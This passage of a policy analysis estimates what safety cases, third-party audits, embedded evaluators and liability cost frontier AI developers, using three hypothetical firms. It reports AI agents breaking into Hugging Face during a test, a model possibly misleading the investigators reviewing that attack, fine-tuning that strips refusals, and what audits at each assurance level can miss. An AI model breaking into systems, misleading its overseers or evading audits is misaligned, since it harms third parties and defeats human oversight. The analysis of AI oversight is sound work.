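Outside evaluators need security too. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer will want an evaluator to protect its unreleased models well, and the evaluator will presumably pass some of the cost on to the developer.

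### What goes into a safety case

A safety case begins with the claim that a system is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues stress that reviewers should treat the system as unsafe until the developer convincingly argues that it isn't. The developer must show that it followed its own safety framework and also explain why following it makes the model safe enough.

The argument then breaks the claim into smaller ones that someone can check. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer consults experts to set "red lines", meaning abilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe, and then argues that its model has none of these abilities. If the model does have any, the developer must instead argue that its safeguards work or that the model wouldn't use those abilities to cause harm.

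The evidence for the smaller claims includes the test results and the scripts that produced them, a report on how the developer looked for risks, and a forecast of how much users might improve the model after release.

Test results alone can't make the safety case. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The sketch's limit is one in ten million for a whole year of public use, and demonstrating that rate for even a single run would take about 30 million runs without a failure. The developer therefore also needs a reason to think that the model is unable to cause such an event, and experts need time to work that reason out.

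Buhl and colleagues separate the cost of documentation, which means keeping records and turning them into an explicit argument, from the cost of risk management, which means doing what the records describe. A safety case adds to the cost of risk management only if the developer's standards were too low before. Developer A already manages its risks under a published framework, so it would mostly pay for documentation. Developer B would probably pay for both.

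Buhl and colleagues give no figures for money or staff time, so the following numbers are assumptions. These numbers exclude the tests themselves, which the earlier table covers.

| Work on the safety case | First case (staff-months) | Update (staff-months) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the claim and the conditions of use | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finding risks and consulting experts | 4 | 1 |
| Constructing the argument | 4 | 1 |
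| Assembling and checking evidence | 5 | 1.5 |
| Forecasting later improvements | 1 | 0.5 |
| Internal review and revision | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** | **5.5** |
| **Cost at $25,000 a month** | **$450,000** | **$137,500** |

These figures are for a model that plainly can't do serious harm. If the argument, evidence and review each took twice as long for a model that could, the first safety case would take 30 staff-months and cost $750,000. B would also have to pay for more red teaming.

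Environmental impact statements, which the US government must write before it takes major actions that significantly affect the environment, provide a loose comparison. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that the average statement took 1,675 days and cost between $250,000 and $2 million. B's assumed cost falls inside that range. The time is more worrying, since a frontier model is obsolete long before 1,675 days have passed. But B's own managers could approve its safety case without the public consultations and multiple agencies that an impact statement involves.

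In the nuclear industry, paperwork is only part of the cost of safety. Quality-control rules also raise the price of ordinary materials. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that this premium makes up 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of steel. Those figures are for building materials, so they can't be used to estimate how many months an AI safety case takes. But they are some evidence that meeting a high standard can cost far more than documenting it, much as monitoring B's training might cost more than its entire safety case.

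### Updates, and cases for training runs

Frequent updates to a safety case can cost more than the first version. OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do, or if new connections to other software raise the risk. If B followed the same schedule and every check led to an update, it would spend $550,000 on updates in two years, more than on the first case, though some checks will presumably find that nothing important has changed.

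The number of safety cases also depends on which models need one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, for certain risks, some that it uses only internally. A developer with several internal models may therefore have to write more safety documents than its released models alone would require.

OpenAI's September proposal to require safety documents for reinforcement learning runs would raise the number further. OpenAI says the documents should cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause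 automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

Suppose B carries out four such runs before a single release. It writes a full case for the first run and updates it for each of the other three, which costs about $860,000 in total, or 0.86% of its revenue. If A carries out 20 runs and can also update a single case, it pays about $3.1 million, or 0.009% of its revenue. B might find the vetoes harder to provide than the money. In a small company, one person may be both chief scientist and head of safety, and giving that person a second veto adds no protection. B would have to hire another senior manager or accept a weaker review.

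On December 1, ai-today.org reported in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) that OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and, at each one, to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't said where the threshold should lie or how a developer could pass, so it's too early to estimate the cost.

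### Free government testing

Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could take over some of this work. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for CAISI to be the main federal body for frontier AI safety. When an institute tests a model for free, it subsidizes the developer.

If an institute ran the human comparison group for B and did half of the specialists' work, B would save $490,000, or 27% of its testing costs. B would still need a secure environment and staff to help the testers use the model. The saving would equal 0.49% of B's revenue but only 0.0014% of A's, so equal access to free testing would help small developers most.

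Developers may not get equal access, though. An institute with limited staff has good reason to start with the most capable or most widely used models, which usually belong to large companies. The subsidy would then go mainly to those companies. To help new firms, a government could reserve some testing capacity for developers below a revenue threshold, or publish its tests so that anyone could run them. The drawback of publishing is that models may later be trained on the tests.

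### Reusing the base model's safety case

Developer C, which adapts open models, can sometimes save a great deal by relying on the original developer's safety case. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for further training that uses about 10% of the computing in the original run. For a run that cost $140 million, 10% is $14 million, nearly three times C's yearly revenue. If the original case argues that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, C's modest changes are likely to fall within the margin.

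C might then need only a month of staff time to compare its product with the original case, plus a small set of repeated tests. With 100 tasks, five runs each and $5 per run, the tests cost $2,500 and the whole exercise $27,500, or 0.55% of C's revenue. (All of these figures are assumptions, and C needs a case only if its customers ask for one.)

Reuse fails when the original argument depends on safeguards. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken the refusals, sometimes when the new examples look harmless. Very little computing can be enough to do this, so C could stay far inside the 10% margin and still have a model that no longer refuses. C would therefore have to retest the refusals and might have to restore them. If that took six staff-months and 40 days of red teaming, it would cost $210,000, or 4.2% of C's revenue.

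Other safeguards don't come with the model C downloads. In the sketch, users reach the model through an account with its developer, and an automated assistant checks for misuse. Someone who downloads an open model runs it on their own computers, where nobody monitors it unless they set up the monitoring themselves. An argument that depends on the original developer's monitoring therefore doesn't apply to C's product.

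C's training data can also undermine an argument from inability. If C trains a general model on specialist material in biology or computer security, the model may gain new abilities. C would then need new tests in that field, and perhaps a full safety case, which would cost 9% of its revenue even at the lower of the two costs assumed for B. The amount of computing used in the training is a poor guide to whether new tests are needed, because a little well-chosen data can matter more than a lot of ordinary text.

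The original margin also allows for only one year of expected improvements in the prompts and software that people use with the model. By the time the margin runs out, the original developer may no longer want to write a new case for a model it gave away. C also needs to be able to read the original case to reuse it, and Buhl and colleagues expect that some safety cases won't be fully public.

The original developer's choices therefore affect C's costs as much as C's own choices do. C can lower its costs by picking a base model with a published safety case that doesn't depend on removable safeguards. Such a model will probably be less capable than the best available, because it gets harder to argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm as models improve.

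### Automating the work

AI systems may take over some of the testing and documentation. O'Keefe and Frazier expect them to run evaluations, attack other models to find weaknesses, compile reports and track changes in the law. They don't expect AI to replace red teaming that depends on human participants, or physical security at data centers. Automation also can't shorten a waiting period set by law.

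They argue that tests by human experts may be "manageable for a large firm but prohibitive for a smaller one". That worry is fair, but it depends on how small the firm is. The $1.8 million in the worked example is 1.8% of B's revenue, which is unwelcome but bearable. For a firm that spends $10 million on computing, the lower limit in the bill they sketch, the same tests would add 18% to that spending. For C, the tests would take 36% of revenue.

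Their remedy is an "automatability trigger", which would let a rule take effect only once an official had found that an automated tool could check compliance accurately and at a capped price. The draft uses $10,000 per model as a placeholder for the cap, not as an estimate of what testing costs. That is 1/180 of the total in the worked example. No developer, whatever its size, would have to pay for manual testing under such a rule before a cheap tool existed.

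O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the idea's main weakness is that dangerous abilities may arrive before cheap tools to test for them. The rule would then not be in force when it was needed. They also note that a malicious developer could use an automated test for a dangerous ability as a training target. They suggest that regulators might wait until several suppliers exist, because if only one or two companies sold an approved tool, those companies could charge high prices.

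If automation halved the work of B's specialists and red-teamers and the labor on its first safety case, B would save $625,000, or 28% of the $2.25 million that testing and the case cost together. But automated testers use computing too, and if the cost per run tripled over the same period, B would pay another $720,000 to run its tests. Automation should help most where the model under test is cheap to run, which favors firms like C over new firms at the frontier.

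## Costing a third-party audit

A developer's own tests and safety case come from people whose employer wants to release the model. In an audit, someone else checks their work. The yearly cost is roughly

*f* × (*d* × *w* + *q* + *h*)

where *f* is the number of audits a year, *d* the auditor-days in each, *w* the price of a day, *q* the cost of computing and secure equipment, and *h* the time the developer's own staff spend finding records and answering questions. The auditor's invoice leaves out *h*, which makes it easy to forget.

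### What the auditor examines

The cheapest audit covers only documents. The auditor reads the developer's safety framework, compares it with the law, and asks for records showing that staff followed the framework. An audit of a model also requires tests, and an audit of the whole company examines its unreleased models, its security and how managers decide what to release.

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should examine the whole company, because a narrow audit can be correct and still mislead. A developer may guard its public product well while its staff use a more capable internal model with wider permissions. Or it may run a secure public service but store the model's weights (its trained parameters) carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

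The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of frontier developers, describes a smaller role for outsiders, in which they confirm particular evaluations or safety claims where appropriate and supplement the developer's own assessment teams. This is much cheaper, but an outsider who checks only the claims they are given may never learn about the internal model.

### How deeply the auditor can look

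An auditor who can only send a model questions and read its answers has "black-box" access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that such access supports weaker conclusions than access to the weights and to records of how the developer built the model.

A model that refuses 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack may be unable to help, or it may be able to but have learned to refuse. An auditor with only black-box access has to keep guessing at wordings that might get past the refusals. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, or train the model a little further to remove the refusals and see what it can do. Training records can also show that the model had already seen the test questions.

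An audit with deeper access to a model costs more because the auditor needs specialists who can work with the model's internals, and the developer needs to give them a secure place to do it. Giving an auditor access to the weights also creates a risk that the auditor will leak them.

The timing of an audit also matters. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells and performs evaluations, so it benefits if developers accept this argument, but it still seems right for any danger that arises while the developer is training a model or using it internally.

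Until recently most outsiders got much less access. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Anthropic's external evaluators used the same kind of programming interface that customers use, with settings that stopped Anthropic from storing their test questions.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine scope, access and time into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means readers can be more confident in the auditor's conclusion, whether favorable or unfavorable.

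| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor may miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with some filters switched off; a few internal documents | Differences between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some model internals, full safety cases, sample logs, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
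| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models and their weights, training data and important decisions as managers make them | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates with "very high uncertainty". They don't separate AAL-3 from AAL-4, which would presumably cost more because it needs several independent teams. The estimates also come from people with some reason to make audits look affordable. Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that Brundage had just founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. AVERI also endorsed the Illinois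 audit bill, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers get, and compares release records with what staff say in interviews. These checks would expose carelessness or selective reporting of favorable results, but not determined fraud.

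Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones, such as those that have recently been within three months of the best. Developer B might therefore need an AAL-2 audit despite its size. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Nobody had yet sold either audit, so any price for them is a guess.

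### How often

One deep review a year may be enough for a company's management, which changes slowly, but a new model can make last month's findings obsolete. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change.

A developer may have more than one review a year. METR reviewed one Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models in October 2025 and another, for Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. Brundage and colleagues count the earlier review among the first AAL-1 audits. At their prices, two such audits a year would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million, which is 0.6% to 1.2% of B's revenue and less than 0.004% of A's.

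### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates in the table below are based on the number of auditor-days instead. All the figures are assumptions except the $400,000 of computing in the high case, which comes from a real investigation. The day rate is $2,500 throughout, about twice the daily cost of the specialists in the earlier examples, because an auditing firm must also pay for management, insurance and time between clients.

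| | Low: documents | Middle: one model | High: company practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor-days | 60 | 200 | 600 |
| Auditor's fee | $150,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Computing and secure equipment | None | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Developer's staff time | 2 months, $50,000 | 6 months, $150,000 | 16 months, $400,000 |
| **Total** | **$200,000** | **$700,000** | **$2,400,000** |
| Share of Developer A's revenue | 0.0006% | 0.002% | 0.007% |
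| Share of Developer B's revenue | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Share of Developer C's revenue | 4% | 14% | 48% |

Excluding the developer's staff time, the middle estimate is $550,000 and the high estimate is $2 million. Both are consistent with Brundage and colleagues' figures for AAL-1 and AAL-2, although the high estimate suggests that an AAL-2 audit might cost well over $1 million.

The table probably understates Developer A's cost, since A has more models and more staff to interview. Even if its high audit took five times as much of everything, A would pay only $12 million, or 0.03% of its revenue.

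An Illinois audit should cost closer to the low estimate, because it covers compliance with the Act. A developer just over the $500 million threshold would pay about $200,000, or 0.04% of its revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, five times as much, so skipping the audit would save money only if the developer expected to escape the fine.

Computing is the cost that someone used to buying financial audits is least likely to expect. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR investigate, which used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An OpenAI model read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages between them. The investigation took six days instead of the planned two.

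OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and providing them presumably cost it less than their list price. B might have to buy the same amount of computing from another company, in which case a single investigation would cost 0.4% of B's annual revenue, excluding the investigators' pay.

Developer C is unlikely to need any of these audits. If a customer insisted on an outside check of C's changes, 15 auditor-days and half a month of C's staff time would cost $50,000, or 1% of C's revenue. Because C builds on open models, the auditor could download the original weights without asking the original developer, although the training records would remain private.

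### The European figures

An often-quoted estimate of the cost of AI rules is that a quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. It comes from a 2021 study that the think tank CEPS led for the European Commission while the EU was preparing its AI Act.

These figures cover the quality management system that the Act requires from companies supplying "high-risk" AI applications, such as software that screens job applicants. The system consists of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product, along with the staff who carry them out. This expense is not an auditor's fee, and the Act covers frontier models under separate rules for general-purpose AI. The €193,000 therefore shouldn't be added to B's bill merely because B trains a large model.

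The figures might apply to C if it adapted an open model into a hiring tool. If it had no quality management system, it would then pay 3.9% to 6.6% of its yearly revenue to set one up and 1.4% a year afterwards, assuming one euro equals one dollar. A company that already had such a system, perhaps because it also makes medical devices, would only need to extend it.

### Evaluators inside the company

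In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Embedded evaluators can see models during training and talk to the people who build them, which removes some of the limits of a short external audit.

Anthropic began working with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that how to pay evaluators was still an open question that month.

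OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and lists four assessors. ITPro reports that METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mostly help OpenAI's own researchers, a role the newsletter thezvi compares to contract work. If OpenAI would have bought that research anyway, its cost should be counted as research rather than assurance.

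The nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the financial terms. Transluce accepts no payment, while OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and office space. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

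Transluce says the pilots don't provide employee-like access, and thezvi argues that as a whole they fall short of Altman's promise. For example, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

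Evaluators also need the developer's employees to be willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive company information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, CNBC reports.

The 24 person-months that Apollo's team will spend at OpenAI would cost $600,000 at the assumed staff rate. An auditing firm charging $2,500 a day would bill about $1.26 million for the same time, assuming 21 working days a month. These are estimates of what the developer or a charity's donors would have to pay between them, and OpenAI's actual share is unknown.

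Developer B could afford to host a team like this, whether or not the evaluators charged for their work. If they worked for free, B might spend $400,000 on computing, $120,000 on offices and devices, and $150,000 on six staff-months of its own for security, legal work and answering questions. The total of $670,000 is 0.67% of B's revenue. If the evaluators charged the commercial rate, B would pay about $1.9 million. For Developer C, the hosting costs alone would be 13% of revenue.

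B might find it harder to spare its engineers than the money. Only one or two people at B may be able to answer a question about a training run, and they are probably also the ones keeping it going. But B has less to examine, so it could host a team of two or three during its one major training run and let them work remotely for the rest of the year, if it could protect its model well enough. Secure computing systems may eventually help. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other, but it covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

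### When the audited company pays

An auditor that expects repeat business has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. The Illinois rule that fees may not depend on the result removes only the most direct incentive to report a favorable one, because the client can still hire a different auditor the next year.

Let *V* be the profit an auditor expects from keeping a client, *p* the chance that a critical report loses it that client, *x* the chance that a fault it concealed becomes public, and *Z* what it would then lose through damages and a ruined reputation. Honesty pays, in purely financial terms, if

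*x* × *Z* > *p* × *V*

If an auditor makes a 20% profit on the $1.5 million fee from the high estimate and expects five more years of work at that annual fee, *V* is $1.5 million. A critical report with a 50% chance of losing the client would then cost the auditor $750,000 on average. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, *Z* has to exceed $7.5 million for honesty to be the more profitable choice.

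A contract that capped the auditor's liability at its fee would contribute only $1.5 million of the $7.5 million. The other $6 million would have to come from the auditor's reputation, and a consulting firm that does AI audits as a sideline may not value its reputation in the field that highly.

Greater liability gives the auditor a stronger reason to be honest, but it also raises the fee. If each audit carried a 1% chance of a $7.5 million payout, the auditor would have to charge at least $75,000 more to break even. This would add 5% to the fee for the more expensive audit but 50% to the fee for the cheaper one. Legislators who want to keep audits affordable for small developers could make the auditor's liability proportional to the scope of its work.

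Another remedy is to limit how much an auditor earns from any one client. Brundage and colleagues report that in other fields, concern usually begins when one client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees. To sell a single $1.5 million audit within those limits, an auditor would need $10 million to $15 million in total fees. By comparison, METR spent $8.2 million in total in 2025. An auditor that divided its time equally among the six companies in the White House accord would get about 17% of its fees from each, which is above both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, though an auditor could also take on other kinds of client.

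Some evaluators refuse cash from developers to avoid depending on them financially. AVERI accepts computing credits from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Credits matter less than cash because they can't be used to pay salaries. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access, and may worry about losing it after a harsh report.

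The developers' control over publication makes this worry reasonable. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval of full texts. Both companies still choose their evaluators.

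A more thorough solution is for developers to pay into a common fund, which an independent body uses to hire auditors and assign them to developers. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3, and want progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026.

How audits are paid for also affects new firms' ability to enter the market. Suppose A and B each need the $2.4 million audit. If each pays for its own, B spends 2.4% of its revenue. If they share the $4.8 million in proportion to revenue, each pays about 0.014% of its revenue, or $14,000 for B. A would pay nearly all of the total, including for its competitor's audit, and could fairly object if B's poor records made that audit longer. The fund could address this objection by charging developers for avoidable extra work.

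### Too few auditors

Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Independence rules shrink the pool of auditors further, because many experts own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting these experts work on narrow technical questions if they disclose their interests, while someone who holds no shares directly leads the audit.

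These audits would require few auditors in absolute terms. If each of the six accord signatories had one high audit a year, they would need 3,600 auditor-days, or 18 people who each work 200 days for clients. Two audits a year, or a permanent team of six inside each company, would take 36 people. That is more than the 27 specialists that METR's whole 2025 budget could have paid for.

Measures to protect trade secrets could raise the number of evaluators needed. Reuters reports that the developers and evaluators discussed barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Without such a rule, a team that carries out six-week assessments could serve eight developers in a year. If the rule kept the team with one developer all year, the other seven would need other evaluators.

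If the shortage doubled the day rate to $5,000, the high audit would cost $3.9 million. The extra $1.5 million is 1.5% of B's revenue but 0.004% of A's, so A could easily outbid B for the best auditors. A can also offer several years of steady work, which an auditor may prefer to a single job for a firm that might run out of money.

If B had to finish its audit before releasing a model, a four-week wait would cost it about $42 million at the rate of loss assumed earlier. That is more than ten times the price of the audit, even at the doubled day rate. The Illinois audit isn't a condition of release, so it shouldn't cause this delay, but a customer or investor who demands an audit report before signing a contract could cause one.

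More auditors may come from outside the field. Accenture's work with Anthropic shows that large consulting firms are interested, and firms that test computer security already have many of the skills needed to check how a developer protects its weights. But new auditors need to gain experience. If newcomers need a developer's approval to publish their reports and experienced evaluators don't, customers will have good reason to prefer the experienced ones, and the shortage will last longer.

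AI could do more of the reading, as it did in METR's investigation. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI, according to TNW. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them, and a version of the same model had taken part in the attack. Automation will save fewer days than it appears to until auditors can check the AI's work cheaply.

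Legislators can phase in audits as the number of auditors grows, or reserve some auditors' time for small developers. They can also excuse a developer that has looked for a qualified auditor and found none, much as the EU's code of practice does for outside evaluators. That would protect B from a delay the law had caused, but B would still have no report to show a customer who wanted one.

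## Estimating the liability a developer faces

Tests and audits should make accidents rarer, but a developer may have to compensate the victims of those that still happen. An estimate of that cost depends on the legal grounds for holding the developer liable, the size of the possible losses, and the developer's assets, which limit how much victims can collect from it.

### Legal grounds for making a developer pay

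Most claims over harm from AI fall under tort law, which lets people sue those who have wrongfully injured them. The most general ground for suing is negligence, under which anyone who injures a person or damages property by failing to take reasonable care has to pay. The duty to take reasonable care applies to AI developers without any new statute, according to *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey for the research organization RAND.

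What counts as reasonable care depends heavily on what other developers do. If most of the industry red-teams its models, a court will probably treat a developer's failure to do so as strong evidence of negligence. Large developers' practices therefore affect small firms' liability, even where safety statutes exempt those firms.

Suppose Developer B has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm, and that skipping the usual tests would raise the chance of a court finding it negligent from 30% to 60%. Running the tests would then save B $1.5 million a year in expected damages. That is most of the $1.8 million the tests cost in the earlier example, before counting any accidents they prevent. (The probabilities and the size of the harm are assumptions.)

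The outcome of a negligence claim is harder to predict when a criminal misuses the model. Most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's wrongdoing if that wrongdoing was reasonably foreseeable, but according to the RAND primer, courts interpret "foreseeable" differently and some may refuse to hold developers liable at all. Each state also has its own tort law, so after an accident with victims across the country, a developer could face many suits under different rules. This gives it a strong reason to settle even if it expects to win most of them.

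Product liability can be stricter than negligence. According to LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a commercial seller must pay for injuries from the foreseeable use of a product with a defective design, a manufacturing fault or faulty accompanying information. But it isn't clear that an AI model is a product. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that plainly applies to AI developers.

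Even if courts call models products, product liability rules apply to commercial sales, so they would exclude models that a developer only uses internally, stolen models, and many models that developers give away. An injured customer of Developer C, which sells a product based on a free model, might have a product liability claim against C but would have to prove negligence to win against the firm that trained the model.

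A contract can limit what a customer may claim, for example by capping the developer's liability at the fees the customer paid over the past year. But regardless of any contract, a developer owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Someone who never agreed to the terms of service can still sue for the full loss. A contract can also add to a developer's liability if the developer promises to pay claims that others bring against its customers.

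Section 230, a US law, shields websites from liability for what their users post. It doesn't cover software in general, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, so AI developers may not be able to rely on it.

Under copyright law, a developer may owe damages even if its model causes no accident. US courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work that a company copied illegally, and up to $150,000 if the copying was willful. The owner doesn't have to prove a financial loss. Because developers copy millions of works, the total can be very large. Developers can also be liable for defamation when a model makes false statements that damage someone's reputation.

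Some legal scholars want to go further and introduce strict liability for advanced AI, which would make the developer pay for harm even if it had been careful. US law already treats some "abnormally dangerous" activities this way. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the example of someone blasting dynamite, who must compensate a bystander hit by rubble however careful they were. Weil thinks developing frontier AI belongs in the same group.

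Ramakrishnan disagrees because AI models also benefit many people who never pay the developer. A model that finds security holes could protect millions of computers, but its developer would earn only a fraction of that benefit while paying for all the harm. The developer might then keep a useful model off the market. This objection seems fair for models that greatly benefit outsiders, but it is weaker for a dangerous internal experiment.

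If victims could prove negligence after only one accident in four, a switch to strict liability would roughly quadruple the damages that Developer A should expect to pay.

### What courts have decided since 2024

Courts have decided little about AI developers' liability, despite the number of lawsuits. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blamed a chatbot for the death of her teenage son. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. The companies didn't disclose the settlement amounts, which would have been the most useful figures for estimating what liability costs a developer.

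OpenAI faces more and more similar suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three more in San Francisco on October 16, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The grounds include negligence, product liability and wrongful death, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). On October 27, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for stopping the medication that controlled her seizures.

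The Wan family's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported in City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, is part of a coordinated group of product liability claims over GPT-4o. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model was no longer available. No court had ruled on the family's allegations when the article appeared. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in a San Francisco courtroom still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

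The Wan complaint relies partly on OpenAI's safety rules. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the family's lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rulebook doesn't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but gives its medical advice guidance less authority. They argue that the company therefore knew how to build the safeguard Wan needed.

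A developer's published safety documents can be used against it in court. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and considers this a reason not to rely on lawsuits alone. The threat may also raise the cost of a safety case, since a cautious developer will have lawyers read every draft.

Defamation suits have had mixed results. A Georgia court dismissed a radio host's case against OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false claim hadn't believed it. But in September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let part of James Keene's suit against Google proceed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene alleges that Google's AI summaries falsely said he was serving a life sentence for murder, and that false statements continued long after he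 complained.

A Munich court has held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, and Google is contesting the ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). If continuing to show false summaries after a complaint turns out to affect liability, a team that corrects errors promptly could be a cheap precaution.

Ramakrishnan lists one California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously and another that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

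### Three sizes of loss

To estimate liability, it helps to sort losses into frequent small ones, isolated large ones, and catastrophes. "Small" refers only to the sum relative to a large developer's revenue. The suits over deaths belong in the first group because families file them often. So does the claim by the Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac, who lost a concert booking after Google's AI summary called him a sex offender. He seeks at least $1.5 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*.

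The cost of frequent losses is the number of claims times the average cost of each, including legal fees. If developers get one claim a year for every $100 million of revenue, and the average claim costs $1 million, each pays 1% of its revenue on average. However, that percentage varies more from year to year for smaller developers. Developer A gets about 350 claims a year and will nearly always pay between $310 million and $390 million. Developer B gets one claim a year on average but has an 8% chance of getting at least three. Developer C has a 5% chance of a claim in any year, and an average claim would cost a fifth of its revenue.

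Wolf River Electric's suit against Google is an example of a large, isolated loss. Wolf River, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that unusually many customers were cancelling contracts. Bensinger reports in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* that customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, though the state had never sued it. Wolf River claims at least $110 million, which is more than B's yearly revenue and over five times C's total assets.

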